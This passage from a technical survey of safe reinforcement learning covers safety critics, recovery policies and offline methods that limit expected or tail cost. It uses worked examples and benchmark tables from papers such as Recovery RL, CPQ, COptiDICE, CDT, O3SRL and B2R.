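The Recovery RL paper compares its method with five earlier ones on six simulated tasks, with ten runs each. Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method's. The paper also reports a test on the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot, which had to reach a target without touching obstacles, guided only by camera images. There the ratio was about three times higher, over three runs per method.

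The ratio does not measure the number of violations, since 1,000 successes with 100 violations score about the same as 100 successes with 10 violations. The tuning may also have favoured Recovery RL, because Thananjeyan and colleagues chose the discount factor and threshold for their own method and then used the same values for the other methods that used the critic.

In further tests on Object Extraction, performance dropped sharply without pretraining on the log. It dropped much less when the critic and recovery policy stopped learning online. A log of 1,000 transitions was enough for good performance, but smaller logs were not. The planner worked much better than the network on this task, possibly because it could compensate for errors in the critic.

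### How early the switch can happen

The discount factor and threshold together limit how much warning the critic can give. If failure is certain in $k$ steps, an accurate critic's estimate is $\gamma_{\text{risk}}^k$. The recovery policy takes over only if

$$\gamma_{\text{risk}}^k > \varepsilon, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad k < \frac{\ln \varepsilon}{\ln \gamma_{\text{risk}}}.$$

On the first navigation task, the settings were $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 0.8$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$. Since $0.8^5 = 0.33$ and $0.8^6 = 0.26$, the switch can happen at most five steps before a certain failure. If the failure has only a 50 percent chance, the longest warning is two steps. The settings for other tasks give similarly short warnings:

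| Task | $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ | $\varepsilon$ | Longest warning of a certain failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 5 steps |
| Navigation 2 | 0.65 | 0.2 | 3 steps |
| Maze | 0.5 | 0.15 | 2 steps |
| Object Extraction, with planner | 0.85 | 0.35 | 6 steps |
| Surgical robot | 0.55 | 0.05 | 5 steps |

Two steps may be enough for a small robot that can stop almost at once, but not for the turbine. At fuel 0.7 and humming 4, keeping the fuel unchanged makes the third transition fatal, whatever the agent does next. A perfect critic with the Maze settings would value that action at $0.5^3 = 0.125$, which is below the threshold, so the agent would keep the fuel unchanged and could no longer recover. With the Navigation 1 settings, the value would be 0.51, and the recovery policy would take over in time. But those settings would also fail if damage became unavoidable ten steps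 ahead, because $0.8^{10}$ is only 0.11.

A slow hazard therefore needs a higher discount factor or a lower threshold, but both have drawbacks. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that when the discount factor is too high, predicted risk spreads over so much of the state space that safe and unsafe states become hard to tell apart. A lower threshold makes small errors in predicted risk matter more. At $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 0.8$, a 20-step warning requires a threshold of about 0.01, so an error of one percentage point could trigger a needless recovery or hide a real danger.

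In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) chose a much longer warning time for a real robot arm that learns to plug in a USB connector. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a threshold of 0.65, their critic can react about 40 steps before a failure that is certain to happen, or about four seconds at the arm's ten decisions per second. Because the critic must predict accurately over a longer period, they also measure how uncertain its predictions are.

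### Constraining, rejecting and correcting actions

The method of Srinivasan and colleagues, called SQRL, has no recovery policy. The agent first practises where failures are tolerable, for instance in a simulator or at low speed, and trains its critic there. It then moves to the real task, where the critic has two jobs. It rejects actions whose predicted risk exceeds the threshold, and the agent chooses among the rest, or takes the least risky action if none passes. The predicted risk also enters the task policy's objective, which gains the term

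$$\nu\,\big(\varepsilon - Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)\big),$$

where the multiplier $\nu$ rises while the predicted risk is above the threshold. The task policy thus learns to propose safer actions itself.

All of the tests were in simulation. A four-legged robot that had practised walking at 0.3 metres per second learned to walk at 0.4. While learning this, it fell about 5 percent of the time, about a third as often as an agent without the critic. In another task, an agent with noisy movements could cross a narrow bridge between lava pits or take a long detour. It took the detour when the threshold was 0.05 and the bridge when it was 0.2, and it fell in 1 percent of cases. In a third task, where a robot hand had to turn a cube, the critic was too cautious. The hand dropped the cube less often than with any other method, but an unconstrained agent performed the task better.

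Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy the agent tries stays within the threshold, but only if the critic is exact, the practice data cover everything the agent meets later, and a safe action is always available. The threshold applies to the discounted probability of failure, so a policy that is certain to fail can still satisfy it if the failure is far enough in the future.

Because a real critic makes errors, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, train theirs to err on the side of caution. To the usual squared error in the critic's equation they add

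$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[Q(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big),$$

where $D$ is the record of past experience. Minimising this term lowers the predicted risk of recorded actions and raises that of actions the current policy would choose. An action that the policy favours but the record rarely contains therefore looks more dangerous than the data alone suggest. The idea reverses conservative Q-learning, an offline method that deliberately underestimates the reward of unfamiliar actions.

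Before each step, the agent draws up to 100 candidate actions and rejects those whose predicted risk is above $(1-\gamma)(\chi - \hat V)$, where $\chi$ is the permitted failure probability per episode and $\hat V$ is the recent failure rate. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a limit of 3 percent and a recent rate of 1 percent, the threshold is 0.0002. If the recent rate exceeds the limit, the threshold is negative and no action can meet it, so the agent takes the one with the lowest predicted risk.

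In five simulated tasks, this method reduced failure rates by up to 50 percent compared with earlier methods. The robots still failed quite often early in training, even with the limit set to zero, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute mainly to the critic's errors at that stage. The method can start with a log of failures, but without one the agent has to learn from its own failures. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove a bound on each new policy's failure probability. One term in the bound contains $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 at $\gamma = 0.99$, so the bound is too loose to be useful unless the policy changes very slowly or the critic overestimates risk enough to compensate.

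An older method uses logs to correct actions instead of rejecting them. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, had in mind systems such as data-centre cooling, where sensors already measure the quantity that must stay within a limit. If $m(s)$ is that quantity, for example a temperature, they fit a model that is linear in the action:

$$m(s') \approx m(s) + g(s)^\top a,$$

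where a small neural network computes $g(s)$. If the model predicts that the proposed action $a$ would push the quantity above its limit $M$, a safety layer makes the smallest change that prevents this:

$$a^* = a - \lambda\,g(s), \qquad \lambda = \max\Big(0,\ \frac{m(s) + g(s)^\top a - M}{g(s)^\top g(s)}\Big).$$

Suppose a ball is at position 0.85, the limit is 0.9, and each unit of commanded velocity moves it by 0.1 per step. A command of 1 would take it to 0.95. The formula gives $\lambda = 5$ and a corrected command of 0.5, which takes the ball to the limit.

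Dalal and colleagues trained this model on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. In four simulated tasks, with ten runs each, the agent never violated the limits, while agents with only a penalty for approaching the boundary often violated them. The log has to record the effects of varied actions. When the researchers repeated a single random action throughout each episode, the model's predictions became more accurate but the safety layer worked less well.

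The safety layer needs few recorded failures because it learns how the measured quantity changes, but it predicts only one step ahead. In the turbine example, it would let the agent keep the fuel at 0.7 because the next reward is still well above the fatal threshold. Dalal and colleagues restrict the method to systems where actions have short-term consequences, and they start correcting at a margin before the true limit. The formula also assumes that at most one limit requires correction at a time.

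### Predicting failure with a world model

*Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents FARL, a method for robots that have already learned a task from demonstrations and continue to improve by practice. FARL is designed to prevent failures that a person would have to fix, such as broken objects or a ball that rolls out of reach. It looks several steps ahead with a learned world model, a network that predicts how the robot and its surroundings will respond to actions.

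FARL needs three kinds of recordings. Demonstrations of the task train the task policy. Demonstrations of escapes from near-failures train the recovery policy, which first copies them and then improves through offline reinforcement learning. Recorded failures and the task demonstrations train the world model. During online practice, the task policy keeps learning while the recovery policy and world model stay fixed. Li and colleagues had too little failure data to retrain the recovery policy safely.

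Before the robot executes an action, the world model simulates that action and the task policy's next choices over $H$ steps, and predicts at each step whether a violation occurs. FARL adds up the predictions,

$$C_H = \sum_{i=0}^{H} \gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,i}\;\hat c_{t+i},$$

and calls the recovery policy if the sum exceeds a threshold. Since the simulation uses the current task policy, the check adapts as that policy changes, even though the world model does not. A critic that stopped learning after pretraining would keep judging actions by the behaviour of an older policy.

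In four simulated tasks, Li and colleagues compared FARL with Uni-O4, the algorithm that trains its task policy, used without any protection. FARL had 43.6 percent fewer failed episodes on average. They also replaced each protective part in turn. The table gives the average number of failed episodes during a million steps of practice:

| Simulated task | FARL | With Recovery RL's critic | With a planner as recovery policy |
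|---|---|---|---|
| Push a puck within bounds | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
| Kick a ball within bounds | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| Push a fragile object past a wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
| Push an object around a vase | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |

The world model helped most in the rolling-ball task, where the robot has to anticipate the ball's path. In the vase task, the differences were smaller than the spread between runs. Even the best variant failed hundreds or thousands of times, which would be far too many with real vases.

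In the much shorter real-world tests, a Franka robot arm practised three tasks for 50 episodes each: pushing a supposedly fragile object past a wall, pushing an object while a person moved an obstacle around, and kicking a ball across uneven turf. A person needed 30 to 60 minutes per task to record all three kinds of demonstration by remote control. FARL reduced failures by 73.1 percent on average compared with Uni-O4. This figure is based on failed state-action pairs, so a failure that lasts several steps can count more than once.

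The evidence that FARL also helps the robot learn is weaker. Li and colleagues report that FARL's return rose by an average of 11.3 percent from the start of practice to the end. By the same calculation, the unprotected robot improved by 15.0 percent. FARL started with a higher return on all three tasks and finished higher on two. Their theorem is also about return and gives no bound on the number of failures. It assumes that the recovery policy picks a safe action with high probability in every state, and that safe actions earn more than risky ones.

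When FARL's recovery policy takes over, the task policy learns from the recovery action the robot executed, without the relabelling that Recovery RL needed. Shithil and Liu also store the executed action. Both methods start with demonstrations of the whole task, which may be why they don't need relabelling.

### Learning the risk of a sequence of actions

*Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* (Zhang and Guo, 2025) presents a method called SSkP. One network compresses recorded sequences of ten actions into short codes called skills, and another predicts the risk of using a given skill in a given state. SSkP labels a recorded skill as unsafe if a violation followed within ten steps. It leaves the others unlabelled instead of calling them safe, because a sequence can end just short of an accident.

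This is positive-unlabelled learning, a way to train a classifier with confirmed examples of only one class. Suppose that a tenth of all skills are unsafe. About 100 of 1,000 unlabelled examples are then unsafe as well, and treating all 1,000 as safe would teach the classifier to overlook danger. The method estimates the error on truly safe examples as

$$L_{\text{safe}}(\text{unlabelled}) - \lambda\,L_{\text{safe}}(\text{unsafe}),$$

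where $L_{\text{safe}}$ is the average error from treating a set of examples as safe, and $\lambda$ is the estimated share of unsafe examples, here 0.1. The subtraction removes, on average, what the hidden unsafe examples contribute.

To choose a skill, the agent samples 512 candidates, keeps the 64 with the lowest predicted risk, and samples new candidates around them. After six rounds it picks one and carries out its ten actions. A violation counts equally at any of the ten steps. The disadvantage is that the agent does not check the risk again until it has finished the skill.

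Zhang and Guo tested SSkP on four simulated walking and running robots for a million steps each. They scored each method by dividing its average reward per step by its total number of violations, and averaged the results over three runs. SSkP scored 174 against 146 for Recovery RL on the Cheetah robot, and 8.9 against 7.1 on Hopper. On Ant, SSkP scored 23.5 and Recovery RL 13.1, but a third method scored 28.7. On Humanoid, SSkP and Recovery RL were almost equal, at 0.72 and 0.71.

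### Failures in the log and at the handover

A safety critic cannot learn which actions are risky from a log without failures. If $c_t$ is always 0, then a predicted risk of 0 everywhere satisfies the critic's equation, and every action is classified as safe. One option is to cause failures on purpose, which is reasonable when the worst result is a toppled block but not when it is a wrecked turbine. For the turbine, an engineer could instead count strong humming as a violation, so that the log contains near-failures, although the agent would then also avoid some harmless states.

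The recorded failures should also resemble those the learning robot is likely to cause. In simulation, Li and colleagues therefore collected failures by adding noise to the same pretrained policy that would later practise online. Shithil and Liu tested how well safety critics work when conditions differ from those in the log. They used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsafe runs the critic detects and the share of safe runs it passes, so guessing scores 0.5. Changing the camera angles and block positions in a simulated task lowered an ordinary safety critic's score from 0.85 to 0.66. On the real USB task, unfamiliar objects and cable layouts lowered it from 0.70 to 0.58.

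Their own critic estimates the risk and its uncertainty, and the recovery policy takes over if either is too high. In three-hour training sessions on the USB task, the robot had an average of 15 unsafe events with this rule, 35 with an ordinary critic and 56 with no recovery policy. Its final success rates were 83, 68 and 71 percent, respectively. The uncertainty check accounts for most of the improvement, since the new critic without it allowed 32 unsafe events. Under the changed conditions, however, the full method detected only 57 percent of unsafe runs.

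Another source of error is that the critic's estimate depends on which policy acts next. Suppose a log comes from a robot that always drives into the wall. A critic with $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 0.8$ fitted to that behaviour estimates the risk four steps from the wall at 0.41, although a competent policy would turn around. Underestimating the risk is more dangerous, and a critic fitted to a careful driver does this when a careless one takes over.

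When a critic is trained on experience from all earlier policies, a cautious action looks risky if a poor policy acted after it. Srinivasan and colleagues noticed this problem and therefore fit the critic to recent runs in which it was already filtering the actions. Recovery RL similarly updates its critic with data collected by the task and recovery policies together. The 2008 safety function avoids the problem by assuming that the backup policy always acts next.

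The recovery policy must also be able to prevent a violation once it takes over. Thananjeyan and colleagues checked which policy was in control when violations occurred. On Object Extraction, the recovery policy was already active in 95 to 98 percent of violations, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy could not avert it, perhaps because the switch came too late. They suggest that where a good recovery policy is hard to learn, the critic could trigger a call to a human supervisor instead. That would not have helped with the surgical robot, where the recovery policy was inactive in every violation because the critic had classified the action as safe.

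## Learning from logs under a limit on expected or tail cost

Recovery RL and similar methods keep learning during online practice, so experience corrects some of their critics' errors. A policy learned only from a log gets no such correction before it runs the real system, so its designer has to guard above all against the policy choosing actions whose cost the algorithm has underestimated.

### Why offline policies pick wrongly cheap actions

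Suppose that ten of the actions available in some state never appear in the log, and each has a true cost of 5. The cost critic has to guess. Let its guesses be right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 2. Any single guess is as likely to be too high as too low. But a policy that looks for low cost takes the lowest guess, and the lowest of ten normal draws lies on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean:

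$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{i \le 10} \hat Q_c(s,a_i)\Big] \approx 5 - 1.54 \times 2 \approx 1.9 .$$

Suppose ten untried actions each have a true cost of 5, and their estimated costs have independent normal errors with mean zero and standard deviation 2. If the learner picks the action with the lowest estimate, that estimate averages about 1.9. Under a cost limit of 3, at least one of the ten appears to meet the limit 82 percent of the time, although none does. With 100 such actions, the lowest estimate averages about zero.

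An online agent would try the action, incur the cost of 5 and correct its estimate. Offline, the error stays and spreads, because the critic's cost estimate for each action depends partly on the estimated cost of what the policy would do next. Errors in estimated reward persist and spread in the same way, but there the policy favours overestimates.

There are two basic remedies. Suppose the log also contains an action with a true cost of 4, which the critic estimates to within about 0.2. A designer can keep the policy near the data, so that it can choose only this action. Alternatively, the designer can inflate cost estimates where data are scarce. Adding two standard deviations raises the estimate for the logged action to 4.4 and the lowest estimate among the untried ones from 1.9 to 5.9, so the policy again chooses the logged action. Either remedy would probably keep the policy from ever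 discovering an untried action whose true cost was only 1.

### Multipliers and penalised costs

The most direct offline method takes an algorithm that already stays near the data and adds a cost critic and a multiplier $\lambda$:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}\big[Q_r(s,a) - \lambda\,(Q_c(s,a) - d)\big], \qquad \pi \text{ close to } \pi_\beta .$$

Here $D$ is the log, $\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour policy, and $Q_r$ and $Q_c$ are the estimated future reward and cost. The multiplier rises and falls with the estimated cost, as in WCSAC. BCQ-Lag applies this multiplier to Batch-Constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which trains a network to generate actions like the logged ones and lets the policy change those generated actions only slightly.

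In *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021) used BCQ-Lag as a baseline and argued that the budget and the closeness requirement can conflict. Suppose half the logged actions in a state cost nothing, half cost 10, and the budget is 2. The policy may then take the costly action at most 20 percent of the time. But if the designer measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, and limits it to 0.1, the policy must take the costly action at least 28 percent of the time, which gives an average cost of at least 2.8. Discarding the unsafe half of the log would remove the conflict but also lose high-reward transitions that a better policy could have combined with safe ones.

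Their own method, Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ), drops the closeness requirement and inflates costs. It trains the cost critic to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(Q_c - \text{target})^2\big] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\nu}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big],$$

where $\nu$ produces out-of-distribution actions. The second term pushes up their estimated cost, and the algorithm adjusts $\alpha$ until that cost is about 1.5 times the budget. To identify these actions, CPQ first trains a network to compress logged actions into a short code. If the code for a proposed action looks unusual, the action counts as out-of-distribution.

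The reward critic then ignores future reward from any action whose estimated cost exceeds the budget:

$$Q_r(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\Big[\mathbb{1}\{Q_c(s',a') \le d\}\;Q_r(s',a')\Big].$$

The policy maximises reward values filtered in the same way, so an action over the limit has a value of zero. This is pessimistic only because Xu and colleagues assume that rewards are never negative. If rewards could be negative, the policy might prefer an action over the limit to one within it.

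"Constraints Penalized Q-Learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning" tested CPQ on three simulated robots, with motor torque as the cost. Half of each log came from a safe policy and half from an unsafe one that earned more reward. CPQ earned more reward than BCQ-Lag while staying within the cost limit. The paper's theorem about inflated costs covers actions that are rare in the log but not actions that are absent from it, because the formula divides by an action's frequency.

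### Reweighting the log

Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *COptiDICE*, optimise how often the policy visits each state and action, and derive the policy from these frequencies. Let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be the discounted share of time that a policy spends on a state-action pair, and $d^D(s,a)$ that pair's share of the log. The problem is

$$\max_{d^\pi \ge 0}\; \mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[r] - \alpha\,D_f(d^\pi \,\|\, d^D) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[c] \le \hat c,$$

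where $D_f$ penalises distance from the log and $\hat c$ is a budget per step. A further constraint makes the frequencies consistent with the dynamics, since a system cannot be in a state more often than it starts or arrives there. The algorithm solves for the ratio $w = d^\pi/d^D$, which also gives the cost estimate as a weighted average of recorded costs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[c] = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[w(s,a)\,c(s,a)\big].$$

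Suppose hard braking makes up 10 percent of the steps in a driving log and has a cost of 5, while every other action has a cost of 0. The average cost in the log is then 0.5 per step. A policy that brakes hard 2 percent of the time has $w = 0.2$ on those records and an estimated cost of 0.1 per step. Actions absent from the log have no records to weight, so the estimate does not rely on guesses about them. The formulation also reduces training to a single convex minimisation, whereas a multiplier method adjusts a policy, its critics and $\lambda$ together.

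The estimate still has sampling error. Lee and colleagues point out that this matters more for cost than for reward. To choose the better of two actions, an algorithm needs only the order of their values, but to meet a budget it needs the actual cost. COptiDICE therefore applies the limit to an upper estimate of cost, which it finds by reweighting the records to make the cost as high as possible within a set distance from the original log.

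The experiments used 10,000 small random CMDPs with a budget of 0.1. When the logs came from policies that cost 0.11, only the version with the upper estimate generally met the budget. The other methods stayed close to the logging policy, which already exceeded it. On simulated robots, the version without the upper estimate also violated the limit frequently.

Later methods in this family drop part of the gradient to make training more stable. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2025) shows that this makes the cost estimate wrong. The learned ratio compares only the probabilities of actions within each state, $\pi(a\mid s)/\pi_\beta(a\mid s)$, and does not account for the new policy visiting different states. Suppose the log spends 1 percent of its time at a cliff edge, where each step has a cost of 1, and the new policy spends half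 its time there. The faulty estimate is 0.01 per step instead of 0.5. The paper's correction, CORSDICE, computes the ratio of state frequencies separately and multiplies the two ratios.

### Imitating trajectories with a target reward and cost

The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), published in 2023, does without value estimates. It is a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, and it learns to predict the logged actions. At each step its input includes the reward and cost still to come in the recorded trajectory:

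$$\hat R_t = \sum_{k \ge t} r_k, \qquad \hat C_t = \sum_{k\ge t} c_k, \qquad \min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_D\big[-\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid \hat R_{\le t}, \hat C_{\le t}, s_{\le t}, a_{<t})\big].$$

Once the network is trained, the operator sets starting targets for total reward and total cost, for instance 400 and 10. After each step, the program subtracts that step's reward and cost from the targets. The operator can therefore change the cost target without retraining the network.

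This method does not search for the lowest of many cost estimates, so the ten-action problem does not arise in the same form. But the operator may ask for a combination of reward and cost that no recorded trajectory achieved, and the network then has to extrapolate.

### The DSRL benchmark

Researchers now usually compare these methods on DSRL, a benchmark introduced in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023). Its tasks come from three simulators. Safety-Gymnasium supplies 21 tasks in which robots reach goals, push objects or obey speed limits. Bullet-Safety-Gym supplies 8 with shorter episodes, and the driving simulator MetaDrive supplies 9.

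To create the logs, Liu and colleagues trained online algorithms under many budgets, pooled the trajectories, and thinned out those with nearly the same reward and cost. This left more than 75,000 trajectories, whose behavior ranges from overly cautious to reckless. Logs from a plant always run by one cautious controller would cover a much narrower range of behavior.

The benchmark scores a policy's total reward $R$ and total cost $C$ as

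$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}, \qquad C_{\text{norm}} = \frac{C}{d},$$

where $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest returns seen on the task and $d$ is the budget. (A small constant in the cost formula avoids division by zero.) A policy counts as safe if its average normalised cost is at most 1. The average usually covers three budgets, three training runs and 20 test episodes for each combination, or 180 episodes in all. If 18 of them cost nine times the budget and the rest cost nothing, the average is 0.9 and the policy counts as safe.

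Liu and colleagues published detailed results for 23 of the tasks. Counting the tasks with an average cost within budget gives this picture:

| Method | Tasks within budget, of 23 | Highest average cost, as a multiple of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the whole log | 6 | 13.1 |
| Copying only trajectories within budget | 19 | 3.3 |
| BCQ-Lag | 7 | 18.2 |
| CPQ | 11 | 12.5 |
| COptiDICE | 7 | 7.6 |
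| CDT | 13 | 1.8 |

Simply copying the safe trajectories was the safest method, though it usually earned less reward than CDT. CPQ's cost ranged from 12.5 times the budget on one car task to almost nothing on the driving tasks, where its reward was slightly below zero. Liu and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate cost estimates, which leave the policy almost unpenalised when they are too low and make it overly cautious when they are too high.

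### Setting the multiplier by online optimisation

Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, kept the multiplier but changed how the algorithm sets it. Their method, O3SRL, uses the fact that for a fixed $\lambda$ the constrained problem becomes an ordinary one with the reward

$$r_\lambda = r - \lambda\big(c - (1-\gamma)d\big).$$

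The term $(1-\gamma)d$ spreads the budget over the discounted steps. The algorithm rewrites the rewards in the log with this formula and passes the log to any offline learner.

Choosing $\lambda$ then becomes a game in which one player trains a policy to maximize the total of $r_\lambda$ and the other chooses $\lambda$ to minimize it. Suppose a policy earns 10 and exceeds the budget by 2. The total is 10 at $\lambda = 0$ and 0 at $\lambda = 5$, so the second player chooses 5 and the policy has to cut its cost. If the policy is instead 2 under the budget, the totals are 10 and 20, so the second player returns $\lambda$ to 0.

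"Online optimisation" here means updating $\lambda$ round by round, without contact with the real system. The usual update rules need a new estimate of the policy's cost in every round, and estimates from a log are unreliable. Chemingui and colleagues therefore allow only $K$ values of $\lambda$ and choose among them with EXP3, an algorithm for repeated choice between options with uncertain payoffs. The method gives each value a probability, draws a value, trains the policy on the resulting rewards for a few steps, and lowers the probability of values that produced high totals.

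They prove that after $T$ rounds on a log of $n$ records, the average policy and average penalty are close to the solution of the game, with an error of order

$$\epsilon_{\text{offline}}(n) + \sqrt{K/T} + 1/K .$$

More computation shrinks the last two terms, but only more or better data can reduce the first, which is the offline learner's error. The proof also assumes that the learner returns an unbiased estimate of its policy's value, but the estimate is too optimistic when the policy favors actions whose costs are underestimated. The theorem is about the average of all the policies, whereas the experiments kept only the last one. Support for the method therefore comes mainly from its experimental results.

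Chemingui and colleagues used five penalties between 0 and 5 and a tight budget of 5 on the eight Bullet tasks. Each cell gives normalised reward and then normalised cost:

| Task | CPQ | COptiDICE | CDT | O3SRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 0.09, 2.20 | 0.53, 10.83 | 0.27, 2.57 | 0.25, 0.00 |
| CarRun | 0.93, 0.20 | 0.91, 0.00 | 0.99, 0.90 | 0.96, 0.02 |
| DroneRun | 0.29, 2.35 | 0.68, 15.02 | 0.58, 0.07 | 0.32, 0.68 |
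| AntRun | 0.03, 0.05 | 0.61, 3.26 | 0.70, 1.66 | 0.33, 0.14 |
| BallCircle | 0.56, 1.11 | 0.71, 9.41 | 0.61, 2.03 | 0.62, 0.06 |
| CarCircle | 0.71, 0.00 | 0.49, 10.82 | 0.71, 1.58 | 0.66, 0.11 |
| DroneCircle | −0.21, 0.70 | 0.26, 3.68 | 0.55, 1.14 | 0.49, 0.23 |
| AntCircle | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.18, 17.40 | 0.45, 6.59 | 0.48, 0.00 |

O3SRL was the only method that stayed within budget on all eight tasks. Even FISOR, which is designed to avoid every violation, did so on only six. With a budget of 10, O3SRL stayed within the limit on six of seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks.

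On DroneRun, the average cost over three training runs was 0.68, which is within the budget, but the standard deviation was 1.18. Since costs cannot be negative, these figures imply that one of the three policies had a cost of about twice the budget and the other two had almost none. Training only one policy could therefore have produced one that exceeds the budget.

The method's results also depend on the maximum penalty allowed. With a maximum of 2 instead of 5, cost rose to 13 times the budget on DroneCircle and 8 times on CarCircle. A maximum of 10 kept costs low but usually reduced reward. Chemingui and colleagues found this by running the policies in a simulator, which someone with only a log cannot do.

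Adjusting the penalty during training helps most when the cost budget is large. On DroneCircle with a budget of 5, fixing the penalty at the second-highest of five settings earned a reward of 0.47 with zero safety cost, almost as much as the 0.49 earned by O3SRL, which adjusts the penalty. With a budget of 40, the second-highest fixed penalty earned 0.52, while O3SRL earned 0.65 and used 85 percent of the budget.

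### Treating the cost target as a ceiling

*Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2025) explains CDT's violations differently. CDT treats the cost budget as a level to reach, like the reward target, although the budget is a ceiling. Given a budget of 10, it imitates trajectories that cost about 10. The log may contain few of these, and a small error is enough to exceed the budget. Trajectories that cost 4 would be equally acceptable, but the network learned to imitate them only when given a budget of 4.

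Boundary-to-Region (B2R) first removes every trajectory that exceeds the budget. It then adds the unused budget to the cost target at every step of the others:

$$\hat C'_t = \hat C_t + \big(d - C(\tau)\big),$$

where $C(\tau)$ is the trajectory's total cost. With a budget of 10, a trajectory that cost 4 originally had targets that fell from 4 to 0, and they now fall from 10 to 6. Its states, actions and rewards stay the same. The network thus learns from all the safe trajectories under the same starting target that it will receive in use. B2R also changes how the transformer encodes the order of steps, which reduced cost on some tasks.

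Su and colleagues report average reward and cost over all 38 DSRL tasks. The table includes TraC, a method that classifies whole trajectories as desirable or undesirable and learns from the classification.

| Method | Safety-Gymnasium | Bullet-Safety-Gym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying only trajectories within budget | 0.34, 0.75 | 0.52, 0.82 | 0.18, 0.58 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.50, 3.29 | 0.74, 3.11 | 0.54, 2.05 |
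| CPQ | 0.27, 2.79 | 0.33, 1.12 | −0.06, 0.06 |
| COptiDICE | 0.37, 2.65 | 0.55, 2.55 | 0.58, 2.77 |
| CDT | 0.54, 1.06 | 0.68, 1.04 | 0.42, 0.80 |
| TraC | 0.40, 0.92 | 0.61, 0.52 | 0.35, 0.05 |
| B2R | 0.42, 0.73 | 0.62, 0.50 | 0.72, 0.62 |

B2R kept cost within budget on 35 tasks and exceeded it on the other three, all circling tasks, where cost was 1.4 to 2.1 times the budget. Its clearest gain was in driving, where it earned twice TraC's reward. The two were almost equal on the Bullet tasks. When Su and colleagues left out the shift in the cost target, cost rose on nearly all the tasks they tested, while reward stayed the same.

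Lowering CDT's cost target worked as well as B2R on one task but not on another. On a driving task of medium difficulty, CDT's cost was 1.92 times the budget when the target was the full budget and 1.85 times when the target was 70 percent of it. B2R's cost was 0.63 times the budget, and its reward was slightly higher. On CarCircle, CDT with the 70 percent target had the same reward as B2R and a slightly lower cost.

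The benchmark's safety rule uses the average normalised cost across budgets, which makes B2R look safer than it was on an easy driving task. B2R's normalised costs were 0.26, 1.08 and 0.81 at budgets of 10, 20 and 40. The average is 0.72, so the task counts as safe even though the policy exceeded the budget of 20.

Randomness is a more basic problem for B2R, because its filter keeps trajectories whose cost was low only by luck along with those that were safe. In the earlier example, action A has a cost of 20 with a probability of 5 percent and no cost otherwise. With a budget of 0.5, the filter keeps only the runs in which A had no cost, so the network learns to take A even though its expected cost of 1 is twice the budget. Liu and colleagues had already noticed that CDT struggled on complex tasks with a lot of randomness. Su and colleagues give a safety theorem that assumes accurate cost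 predictions. The theorem states that the cost stays within the budget, but the printed proof allows it to exceed the budget by half of an assumed safety margin.

The filter leaves little data to learn from when safe trajectories are scarce. With 5 percent of the safe trajectories, B2R's cost was about 2.5 times the budget on two circling tasks, and with 20 percent it was within budget on both. But more safe data did not reliably make B2R safer. On a driving task, its cost rose from 0.33 with 5 percent to 2.57 with 20 percent.

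Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, combine a sequence model with learned reward and cost critics. The critics guide training towards actions with high return and few violations. They report better results than strong earlier methods across the 38 tasks, and their policy adapts to new budgets without retraining. Their theory covers nearly deterministic environments.

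### Learning to avoid bad tails from a log

All these methods limit average cost. Two methods from 2021 use a log to improve the worst outcomes instead. *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning* by Urpí, Curi and Krause presents O-RAAC, and *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning* by Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani presents CODAC. Both can maximise the CVaR of return. A critic learns the quantiles of the return from the log, and the average of the lowest quantiles gives the CVaR.

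Like other risk measures computed from logged data alone, these quantiles capture aleatoric uncertainty but can miss epistemic uncertainty. Suppose the log contains 10,000 tries of action A and three tries of action C, all three of which cost 2. The critic learns A's tail of high costs well but learns no such tail for C, even if C is just as risky.

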